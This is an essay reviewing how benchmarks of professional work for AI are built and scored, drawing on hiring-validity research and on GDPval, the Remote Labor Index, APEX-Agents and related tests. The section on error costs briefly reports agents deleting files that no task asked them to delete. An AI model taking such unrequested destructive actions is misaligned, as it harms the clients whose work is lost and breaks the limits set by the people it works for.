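Many medical benchmarks consist of questions from licensing exams, and researchers cite high scores on them when they claim that a model reasons like a physician. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used real clinical data to evaluate popular benchmarks of this kind and found significant gaps in their construct validity. They describe the experiments as a proof of concept, so the result gives a reason to distrust exam scores in medicine but does not show how far the scores mislead. An exam-based benchmark could in principle pass such a test, because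 the test compares it with clinical data and does not reject it just because its questions look unlike a doctor's work.

Not all critics of exams support the alternative OpenAI chose. Narayanan and Kapoor called it misguided to compare a professional with a bot, as GDPval does, and asked for studies of professionals who use AI in their jobs. They considered it far-fetched that ChatGPT could replace professionals. That view was easier to defend in 2023 than in 2025, when graders judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the expert's in nearly half of GDPval's comparisons. The studies they proposed are still the more direct way to find out whether AI helps people who keep their jobs.

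### Signs and samples

Psychologists who study hiring have debated the premise about extrapolation since at least 1968, when Wernimont and Campbell criticised the use of tests as signs, or indicators of an underlying disposition such as mechanical aptitude. They recommended using samples instead, which are examples of the behaviour the job requires. For a job repairing machines, a written test of mechanical comprehension provides a sign, while having the applicant repair a broken gearbox provides a sample. Smith (1991), in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, explains that the recommendation rests on the idea that past performance is the best predictor of future performance. On this reasoning, an employer should look for the required behaviour in an applicant's work history and set a simulation if the history contains none.

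Smith describes a study in which maintenance mechanics at a food-processing company installed pulleys and belts, repaired a gearbox, aligned a motor and fitted a bushing. Their results correlated with supervisors' ratings of their tool use, accuracy and overall mechanical ability, while none of the paper-and-pencil tests had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. A real task may predict better than a written test because it requires people to combine several abilities and reveals their working habits. But Smith also mentions that work samples may identify people with more experience, though not necessarily more aptitude.

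Verbal work samples correlated less strongly with job proficiency than motor ones. In a 1974 review that Smith summarises, 21% of the correlations for verbal samples, such as writing business letters, exceeded 0.50, compared with 43% for motor samples. Most professional-task benchmarks for AI are more like the verbal samples.

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) is the most influential comparison of signs and samples. It summarises 85 years of research on 19 methods of choosing employees. A method's validity here is the correlation between applicants' results and their later job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. Work samples had a validity of 0.54, and tests of general mental ability (roughly what intelligence tests measure) had a validity of 0.51. The figure for ability tests came from more than 32,000 employees in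 515 jobs. It varied with the complexity of the work, from 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs to 0.23 for completely unskilled ones.

The two methods overlapped only partly, with a correlation of 0.38 between them. If a and b are their validities and c is the correlation between them, the validity R of the best combination is given by

R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

which comes to about 0.40, so R is 0.63. An employer who used both would therefore predict performance better than one who used either alone.

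Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that many of the accepted figures were much too high. The main problem was a correction for "range restriction". Suppose a firm hires only people with high test scores. Its employees' scores then lie close together, and the correlation between score and performance is lower among them than it would be among all applicants. The standard correction is

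r′ = U × r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among employees, r′ is the estimate for applicants, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. With r = 0.25 and U = 1.5, for example, the corrected value is 0.36.

The formula is sound, but researchers had been applying it to the wrong studies. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that the estimates of U came from studies that tested applicants and measured their performance later. About 80% of studies instead tested people who already had the job, and firms had almost never used that test to hire them. Their scores usually vary nearly as much as applicants' scores, so U is close to 1 and a correlation of 0.25 needs hardly any correction.

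| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The drop for work samples must have a different cause, because Schmidt and Hunter had been unable to correct that figure for range restriction. The likely cause is newer data, which Sackett and colleagues say changed some of the estimates. Critics of the revision point out that range restriction can also matter among current employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only in unusual conditions. In their example, the firm hired at most one applicant in ten, using a method that correlated above 0.70 with the test under study.

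Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, now have the highest average validity. Other job-specific methods, such as job knowledge tests, also rank near the top. Sackett and colleagues conclude that samples work better than signs on average, but stress that results vary considerably between settings.

Work samples alone have only a very small advantage over ability tests. Their validity was higher by 0.03 in the 1998 estimates and is higher by 0.02 in the current ones. Squaring the current validities shows that each method accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in job performance. If the correlation between the two methods is still 0.38, combining them gives a validity of about 0.39, so using both still helps. The research on hiring is compatible with the premise that samples need less extrapolation, but it does not suggest that a good general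 test is worthless.

### From applicants to models

These figures describe people, and there are reasons to doubt that they apply to AI models. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that tests for humans rely on everyone who takes them sharing the basic features of human intelligence. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in *The Yale Review*, Melanie Mitchell observes that one human skill can often predict similar skills, whereas an AI model may do very well on some problems and fail on others that look much the same. If that is right, signs are less trustworthy for models than for people. An ability test predicts a clerk's performance because the abilities it measures tend to accompany others in humans. Whether the same abilities occur together in models would have to be established separately.

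Work samples also depend, less obviously, on assumptions about human abilities. An employer who watches an applicant repair one gearbox assumes that she will remember the machine next week, ask a colleague when she is stuck, and notice a safety hazard. The test can leave these things out because nearly every applicant can do them. A tester who gives a model the same exercise leaves them out too, but can't assume that the model can do them. Yao's example of the engineer who gets to know her code illustrates this problem. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge some of the gaps in GDPval, which excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge or proprietary software.

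Practice also makes AI scores on work samples harder to interpret. For job applicants, Sackett and colleagues count it as an advantage that people can improve at work samples through study, since an employer can then give useful advice to those who fail. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could do better on GDPval, and it did. The higher score may reflect only practice on tasks of GDPval's type, as with the musician who has already practised the sight-reading piece.

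Range restriction affects AI benchmarks as it does hiring tests. A buyer who compares only the three or four best models is like a firm that has already rejected the weaker applicants. The models' scores are close together, so even a good test may be little help in predicting which of them will perform best in the office. A weak correlation between test scores and work performance among frontier models is therefore poor evidence that the test would fail to separate strong models from weak ones.

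Davis raises a deeper problem for any test that copies a human job. New technology often changes the whole process instead of taking over one person's part in it, so a model's usefulness may not depend on whether it can do what that person did. For example, if a firm let customers generate their own quotes from a live price list, it would no longer matter much how well a model could reproduce the account manager's Excel file.

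If less extrapolation is better, testers also have a reason to go beyond benchmarks and give models real projects. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes a researcher who tried to get AI to do his job, including rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model and writing a publishable article about a dataset. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology calls such exercises "open-world evaluations" and concedes that they often consist of a single run described by the experimenter. In Kane's terms, they make extrapolation easier because they are closer to real work than GDPval is, but they make generalization harder because one project shows little about how the model would do on the next.

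### Readable scores and early warning

Firms want to know where AI could raise productivity, and governments want to know which skills workers will need. *Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) describes how economists have tried to answer these questions by estimating "exposure", or how many of an occupation's tasks AI could affect. Most of these estimates come from expert judgement, surveys or ratings generated by a language model, and they depend heavily on assumptions. One set, which was not based on observing models do the work, suggests that language models alone could affect more than half of the tasks in only 1.8% of US occupations. The share rises to almost 50% when the estimates include the software that developers are likely to build around the models.

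To measure performance, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler had a language model write practical exams for tasks in business, management and computing, such as working out how much tax someone owes. The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The average score rose from 40.5% for models released in 2024 to 66% for those released in 2025. An official can relate these scores to a tax preparer's work much more easily than scores on logic puzzles.

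The exams covered only tasks that a model could do with text alone and without tools, which were 149 of the 2,058 core tasks in those occupations, or 7%. Yet someone who hears that AI scores 66% on office tasks may well conclude that it can do two-thirds of office work. Nobody makes that mistake about a test that involves drawing a pelican. A score that is easy to understand helps the people who have to use it, but that doesn't make it more accurate, and it makes a poor sample more harmful.

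Patwardhan and colleagues gave the last premise, that economic figures arrive late, as their reason for testing models directly. This premise is in tension with the utility problem, because if a technology takes years to affect GDP, flat GDP in 2025 was not good evidence that olympiads and exams had been measuring the wrong thing. The models might have been as capable as their scores suggested, while firms were slow to use them. An advocate of professional tasks can argue either that economic figures come too late to judge a model by or that they already show the old tests to be misleading, but needs further evidence to argue both.

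Professional tasks also have no advantage in timing over other tests. OpenAI published GPT-4's bar exam score on the day it launched the model, well before any effect on law firms, and users can get a new model's drawing of a pelican within minutes. An early score is a warning only if it predicts what happens later. Scores on professional tasks may be better predictors, but only later outcomes can confirm that.

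### Useful tasks and valid tests

The argument gives good reasons to use professional tasks when the conclusion is about professional work, but it does not show that a test's answers must be useful for the test to be valid. Intelligence test scores predict job performance almost as well as work samples do, even though employers have no use for the answers.

A useful task does not guarantee a valid test. Smith describes three exercises for choosing sewing-machine operators, modelled on shirt-making. Applicants aligned pieces of cloth in clips, threaded needles and sewed along a pattern on a slowed-down machine. The correlations between their times and operators' piece-rate earnings were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08, which is effectively zero. Smith suggests that earnings may have been a poor measure of performance. Even so, an employer who trusted the exercises because they resembled the job would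 have had no evidence that they identified good operators.

The history of AI has similar cases in both games and paid work. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and in 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machines very close to "ultra-intelligence". Computers later beat the best players but could do little else. For paid work, MIRI's post gives the example of driving. A researcher in the 1960s might have taken a driverless car as a sign of general intelligence, since driving in traffic seems to require so much of it. Google's engineers got their early cars to drive using methods such as mapping the roads in detail beforehand, and those cars couldn't do anything else either.

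## How professional work is turned into a test score

The exercises for sewing-machine operators looked like the job but did not predict earnings, so it matters how a tester turns a job into a score. The tester has to choose the work, turn it into tasks a model can attempt, decide what counts as a good answer and find a judge. OpenAI has described these steps in detail for GDPval. Other benchmarks of paid work handle them differently. In February 2026, the best score on GDPval was 74%, while the best scores on two similar benchmarks were 4% and 30%.

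### How OpenAI built GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. In each sector they chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages, about five per sector. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that they could not afford to include more sectors or occupations, so the cut-offs partly reflect the cost of collecting tasks.

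GDPval determined whether an occupation was mainly digital by taking the occupation's tasks from O*NET and having GPT-4o label each one as digital or not. Each task's weight was the average of its O*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. Suppose an occupation has three tasks with weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, and only the last is physical. The digital share is 1.4/2.0, or 70%, so the occupation qualifies. GDPval tests only the digital tasks, so a model could match professionals on every GDPval task for an occupation even if up to 40% of the job, by weight, was untested physical work.

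OpenAI then recruited people with at least four years of experience in these occupations, and 14 years on average. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten got to contribute tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished work the expert produced in response. The experts drew on work they had done in their careers, but OpenAI told them to leave out personal and confidential information. If reviewers found any, the experts replaced it with realistic fictional details.

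Every task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation checked that it was typical of the work and that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. Another expert then sent comments back to the writer until the task was good enough. OpenAI's models also screened the submissions for faults, such as tasks that seemed to take only five minutes. Including all the necessary material makes the test fair, but it excludes the many office tasks that require asking someone a question.

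The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the scores in the paper come from those 220. Patwardhan and colleagues say that a task takes an expert 7 hours on average, although a table in their appendix gives 8.6 hours for the full set. The task writers estimated the times themselves, and a few very long tasks raise the average. Half of the tasks take 4 hours or less, while the longest takes 605 hours.

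### From two files to a percentage

Each model produced three answers to each of the 220 public prompts, and three experts made a blind comparison of each answer with the human deliverable. This gives nine verdicts per prompt, or 1,980 per model. The win-or-tie rate is the share of verdicts in which the expert judged the model's work to be as good as or better than the human's.

According to Brand and Burnham, the 74% win-or-tie rate that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached by February 2026 consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. It doesn't mean that the model can do 74% of the work in those occupations. A rate of 50% also doesn't mean that the model is as good as the expert, because ties count in the model's favour. If 14% of comparisons end in a tie, two equally good workers each win 43%, so each has a win-or-tie rate of 57%.

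The experts often disagreed with one another. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same piece of work, agreement is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. The result was 71%. Two graders who each picked a winner by tossing a coin would reach 50%, so the experts were a long way from consensus. When OpenAI showed answers by GPT-5 that had lost to other experts, they considered the model's version the better one in about 23% of cases. Collecting many verdicts evens out individual tastes, but it doesn't correct a preference that most graders share, for instance for a neat layout. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how OpenAI got its graders to judge the work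 as a paying customer would and not by its surface.

Patwardhan and colleagues had a model sort the expert graders' written reasons into types of failure. Graders reported factual errors in only 2% to 3.5% of all samples, depending on the model, and missing content was more common for every model. The models may have seldom got facts wrong, or graders who spent an hour or two on a comparison may have missed errors that a client would have discovered later. The written reasons cannot rule out the second possibility because they only cover what the graders noticed.

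Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5, though it does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with each other. Agreement was lower when it graded strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. The grader also had no internet access and could run only Python. Because of limits like these, OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading.

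Scores also depend on the instructions a model receives. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and look at them before submitting, among other checks. The model then inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. After they also improved the software around the model and had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts, graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer added up to 6.1 points. Neither gain involved retraining the model, so a GDPval score measures a model together with its prompt, software and computing budget.

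Performance fell when OpenAI removed information from the prompts. That experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so readers can't simply subtract the drop from the published scores. The full prompts also don't seem unusually detailed. Experts rated 89% of them as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as instructions at work, and fewer than 3% as overspecified. But the experts were rating finished requests, and in many jobs part of the work is helping a client or manager decide what to ask for.

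### Three other ways to build the test

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses work that clients had already paid for. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Each sample includes the brief, the input files and the finished product. They initially collected 550 projects, and the final benchmark has 240, including a few from outside Upwork. Projects range from 3D models and animations to architecture and data analysis. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

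Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work and whether it fulfils the brief as well as the freelancer's did. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. They report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. This is weak evidence that evaluators would recognise the same successes, because the best system at launch passed only 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time.

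Mazeika and colleagues also excluded real projects that did not fit the test. They left out physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), work that evaluators could not view in a browser (such as back-end programming), and any project that required interaction with people. The files are authentic, but the benchmark reproduces only the part of freelancing between the final brief and the delivery.

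Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to create tests and training data for AI, tried instead to reproduce the clutter of an office. For its benchmark APEX-Agents, teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers acted out client projects for five to ten days. Team members had roles such as partner and analyst, emailed each other, and produced spreadsheets and slides, while one expert played the customer (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). The files from each project became a "world" that an AI agent can search. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. The 33 worlds contain an average of 166 files each, and experts wrote 480 tasks that agents can complete using only the material in them.

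Each task has a rubric of about four true-or-false criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. Another AI model checks the criteria one by one, and it agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 judgements. Checking a short statement about the output is much easier than choosing the better of two reports. Rubrics work well when the important qualities of an answer can be listed in advance, which is more often true of a valuation than of an advertisement.

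*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in replacing human graders. It draws on projects that took experts days or weeks, from 55 fields of digital work. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks, about a tenth of them public, and a program scores most of them by comparing the agent's files with a reference solution. Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet to get any points. In a manufacturing task, for example, the program measures the part's accuracy only if the cutting tool doesn't collide with anything.

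| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Written by experts from past work | Past freelance projects | Written by experts after acting out projects | Experts' past projects |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 | 1,490 |
| Human time | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | About 2 hours on average | Hours to weeks |
| Grader | Experts | Trained evaluators | AI model with a rubric | Mostly programs |
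| A success is work that | is at least as good as an expert's | a client would accept and is at least as good as the freelancer's | meets every criterion | gets full marks |

### Why the scores were 74%, 4% and 30%

In February 2026 the best results were 74% on GDPval, 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 30% on APEX-Agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result on both the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. All three benchmarks measure economically valuable work, but a reader who knew only that could conclude from one score that AI was close to replacing professionals and from another that it was nearly useless. Brand and Burnham, who compared the benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI, attribute the differences to the kind of work, the way the tasks were chosen and the software the models used.

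Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which suit language models, and the prompt and files contain everything needed. About 5% of the tasks have also become easier over time, because they are set in a period that has now passed and a model with web access can look up what happened. For example, one task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025.

The Remote Labor Index consists largely of multimedia work, and models are generally weaker with images, sound and 3D objects than with text. Its projects also take people much longer, but this is probably not the main reason for the low scores. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Models failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly,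 such as transcribing music, and took only minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours.

The first scores on the Remote Labor Index were hard to interpret because the models had unsuitable software. They had one hour per project and few of the programs the work required. Some used a Linux desktop that cannot run Photoshop, while others had to generate videos with a separate model that rendered text inaccurately. The developers then extended the time limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. The poor software may have lowered the first scores, but the models could not have done most of the work even with better software.

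For APEX-Agents, the experts tested drafts on leading models and revised the tasks to make them harder. Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this made the tasks unrepresentative of real work. But the revisions do make a score of 30% poor evidence that AI can do 30% of a banker's tasks, since tasks that models could already do easily were less likely to end up in the benchmark. The pass mark is also strict. When Mercor launched the benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on average but passed only 24.0% of the tasks.

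Brand and Burnham also suspected that Mercor's software lowered the models' scores. Many of its 79 tools were repackaged versions of ordinary Python programs, and the models probably knew the originals better. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) later supported this suspicion with runs of all 480 tasks using different sets of tools. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher when they could use a plain command line, where a user types instructions to the computer, than when they had only specialised tools.

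Even with the same tools, a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks on an average attempt, 40.0% in at least one of eight attempts, and 11.0% in all eight. A firm that can easily recognise a correct answer may care about the 40.0%, because it can run the model repeatedly and keep the good result. The 11.0% matters more if the firm has to rely on the answer without checking it.

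### The newest scores

Scores have risen since February, though not always on the same test. On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 20%, so the improvement over 4% is real.

New working conditions explain part of the rise in scores. Models now get up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. A second AI agent criticises the work, and the first revises it until the second approves it or the budget runs out. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had similar conditions and did much worse than Fable 5, so better conditions cannot explain the whole rise. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, because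 it costs more to run.

The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI model could replace the human evaluators. It adjusted the automated judge until its pass rate on older models matched the human rate of about 3%, then applied it to two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to discover this, and AI judges are often poor at using the software required. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Automated grading may therefore be good enough to compare models but not to estimate how much of the work they can do.

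This distinction matters for GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It uses OpenAI's public tasks, but compares models with one another instead of with human experts. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how the early version worked: two models answered the same prompt, and Gemini 3 Pro judged which answer was better. The results are converted into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a match. On the usual scale, a model that is d points ahead should win a share of

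1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its comparisons.

Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in late November 2026 with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so there is no clear winner. The scale gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1600 points, which means graders should prefer Opus 5.5's work to that model's about 82% of the time under the rating formula. The ratings don't show whether either model is as good as a professional. GPT-5.2 led an early version of the benchmark with 1428 points, but Artificial Analysis (2026) has since reset the scale, so the difference between 1428 and 1866 does not measure progress.

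The newest APEX-Agents scores listed in Mercor's *APEX newsletter* are 82.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 73.5% for Opus 5.5. These probably refer to a revised benchmark, *APEX-Agents 1.1*, which has 240 tasks in 31 worlds, so they should not be compared with February's 30%. Mercor has also ranked models by two different measures. *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* uses the average share of criteria they meet, whereas the leaderboard that Mercor (2026) published with the revision uses the share of tasks they complete on one attempt. Gemini 3 Flash's scores on the two measures differed by more than 15 points. Reliability remains a problem in the revised version, where the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 56.3% of the tasks on all four of its attempts.

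In Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues found that the best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, completed 24.0% of the public tasks. It completed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the 38 hardest, of which no other system completed more than one. They attributed about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that the model lacked specialist knowledge more than the ability to carry out the steps. It often wrote an improvised script where a professional would have used the standard program.

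### What is lost between the job and the test

Sun and colleagues expect that a system that masters their benchmark will be good enough for real industrial use. Brand and Burnham are more cautious about the benchmarks they reviewed. They think systems with very high scores would change professional work the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Their view is better supported, because all of these benchmarks leave out important parts of a job.

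These tests leave out much of the work of finding out what someone wants. In GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the original APEX-Agents, a model cannot show the client a draft and learn that the client meant something else. Models are still erratic at the part of this work that the tests include. In the revised APEX-Agents, Mercor found that the same model might search messy communications for the information it needed on one attempt and not look for it at all on the next.

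The tasks also leave out work with colleagues. Before designing them, Vidgen et al. surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers, who spent only 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs. The rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. APEX-Agents draws its tasks from the core activities, so a model that could do all of them might still be unable to persuade a reluctant client or notice that two partners disagree. The other 53% does not measure what AI cannot do, because some of that time would disappear if AI did the work. A single AI agent would not need meetings to coordinate, for example.

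Test designers have to remove private information, since a law firm, for example, cannot publish its clients' files. But Brand and Burnham suspect that removing it also makes the data simpler. Of the 33 worlds in APEX-Agents, 22 involve only fictional organisations. People who invent a company's accounts know which problem they want the model to find, and may not think to include the old mistakes and unexplained exceptions found in real accounts. The tests also leave out the wider business, with its own policies and strategy.

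A professional is usually responsible for work long after delivering it. A lawyer may have to defend a contract years later, and an analyst updates the same spreadsheet every quarter and remembers why a formula is there. Most tests, however, end when the model submits its files. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tries to address part of this by linking professional assignments so that a model can use what it learned from earlier ones. It also describes another benchmark, ClawMark, in which work lasts several simulated days and the software's state changes in the meantime. These tests can measure whether a model adapts, but they cannot reproduce years of responsibility.

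Finally, benchmark scores rarely reflect the cost of errors. OpenAI's graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, but in the win-or-tie rate these count the same as answers that were merely a little worse than the expert's. Suppose that one model fails 10% of the time and each failure costs $100 to put right. Another fails only 5% of the time, but a fifth of its failures cost $10,000 and the others $100. The expected cost per task is $10 for the first model and

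0.04 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $104

for the second, although the second has the better score. Vidgen and colleagues observed a small example of this kind of risk. In 36 of 30,720 runs, agents deleted files although no task asked them to. The criteria in APEX-Agents cover only what a task requires, so an agent could in principle delete a client's file and still pass.

### Saying what was tested

These omissions don't make the benchmarks useless, but they limit what a score can support. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose that benchmark makers state three things:

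- The work activity, such as analysis, advising or inspection. An occupation is too broad, because it includes many activities, and a skill such as summarising is too narrow.
- The tested setting, which includes the materials and tools provided, the role the model plays and the stage of the work at which it starts.
- The work product that graders score, which may be a number, a document or a change in a database.

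Hua and colleagues sorted 12,464 task descriptions from O*NET into 18 activities so that benchmark makers would have a common vocabulary. They present the list as a starting point because every workplace has its own procedures.

They test the method on a GDPval task in which the model plays a federal grants manager and must create a tool for assessing applicant risk. The work is mainly inspection and design. The task supplies the role, reference materials and answer format, and graders compare the finished document with an expert's. A good result therefore shows that the model can produce a specified compliance document from a fixed prompt, but not that it can administer grants, because nobody used the tool to review an application, recorded a decision or had to justify one to an auditor.

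A realistic-looking task can be small. One APEX-Agents task is to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio, which is its share price divided by its earnings per share. This is ordinary work for an investment banker, but the prompt specifies which share price and earnings figure to use, the date of the document that contains the earnings figure, and the number of decimal places. The model has to find two numbers among many files and divide one by the other. It does not have to decide whether this ratio is a sensible way to value the company, or whether the share price in the spreadsheet is plausible. Vidgen and colleagues chose this example for its brevity, and other tasks with a single number as the answer require many intermediate calculations. Still, 422 of the 480 tasks require only a message, not a spreadsheet, document or presentation.

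Automatic grading can change a task even more. Sun and colleagues would reject a task such as "Design an RPG game with monsters" because a program can't check the result objectively. They would accept reproducing an existing role-playing game in specified software, since a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. Both tasks require some of the same technical skills, but in the second, someone else has already decided what the game should be.

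## Which work is counted and how much each kind weighs

Writing a compliance document from a fixed prompt shows that a model can do one part of one job. Judging how good AI is at work in general also requires knowing which kinds of work the benchmarks include and how to combine the results into one score. Both involve choices that can change which model scores highest.

### Matching benchmark tasks to jobs

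Researchers usually assess which work benchmarks cover by comparing them with O*NET. O*NET divides the US labour market into 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks, each belonging to one occupation (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, 2026). Accountants, for example, prepare adjusting journal entries. O*NET also lists more general activities that many occupations share, such as getting information or working with computers. Researchers can therefore classify a benchmark task by the occupations in which it might occur and the activities it requires.

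Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) did both in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks, and included a benchmark only if at least some of its tasks correspond to real work. They gave GPT-5 the text of a task and the O*NET categories, and asked it to name every category that applied. Many benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, so they drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when further batches added almost no new categories. This left 10,288 tasks. Two people checked the labels by classifying 90 randomly chosen examples themselves. They and GPT-5 agreed on 90.9% of job labels and 89.3% of activity labels.

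The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, mostly programming. Computing and mathematics account for 7.6% of US employment. Wan and colleagues, who cite this research, put mathematics and coding at 39.7% of benchmarking effort and the related occupations at only 3.5% of jobs. Benchmarks overrepresent the field by a factor of about five or eleven, depending on which employment figure is right.

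Other office work hardly appears. Management received 1.4% of the labels, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and law 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that between 70% and 88% of the work in these fields is digital. They think benchmark makers have chosen tasks more for convenience than for economic value. A programming task is easy to describe and a program can check the answer, whereas nobody can quickly check a manager's decision to close a branch.

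Benchmarks cover work activities just as unevenly. They emphasise getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation's workers are weighted by the activity's importance in their job. They give very little attention to interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Law's 0.3% is about 58 of 19,179 labels, so a few dozen labeling mistakes by GPT-5 would change it noticeably. The sampling also limits the influence of very large benchmarks (one with 20,020 tasks contributed only 860), so the shares reflect the variety of tests available more than the amount of testing developers do. A task can also be labeled as relevant to a job without closely resembling the real work.

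### How much of the economy the tests reach

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* applies a similar method to 29 benchmarks. A language model matches each benchmark prompt with O*NET tasks, and a task counts as covered if it has at least five matching prompts. By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Those 208 include 29 of the 36 computing occupations but only 21 of the 56 management occupations and 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

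Much of that 90% is physical work, which no benchmark for software agents could test. Wang and colleagues found that 5,806 O*NET tasks involve a computer, less than a third of the total. Even if all 924 covered tasks were among these, the benchmarks would still cover only about 16% of them.

Calling an occupation "covered" also overstates how well it has been tested. If a model solves three of five prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such prompts runs from about 15% to 95%, which is too wide to be useful to an employer. An occupation also counts as covered even if only one of its tasks is, and O*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers.

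Mercor calls its results provisional and gives several reasons why they may be too low. The 29 benchmarks are not a complete or representative list, and each omission can only reduce the estimated coverage. Mercor limited the number of benchmarks per job family, so it probably understates coverage of software engineering. It also left out benchmarks that the best models have saturated, so work that AI already does well may look untested.

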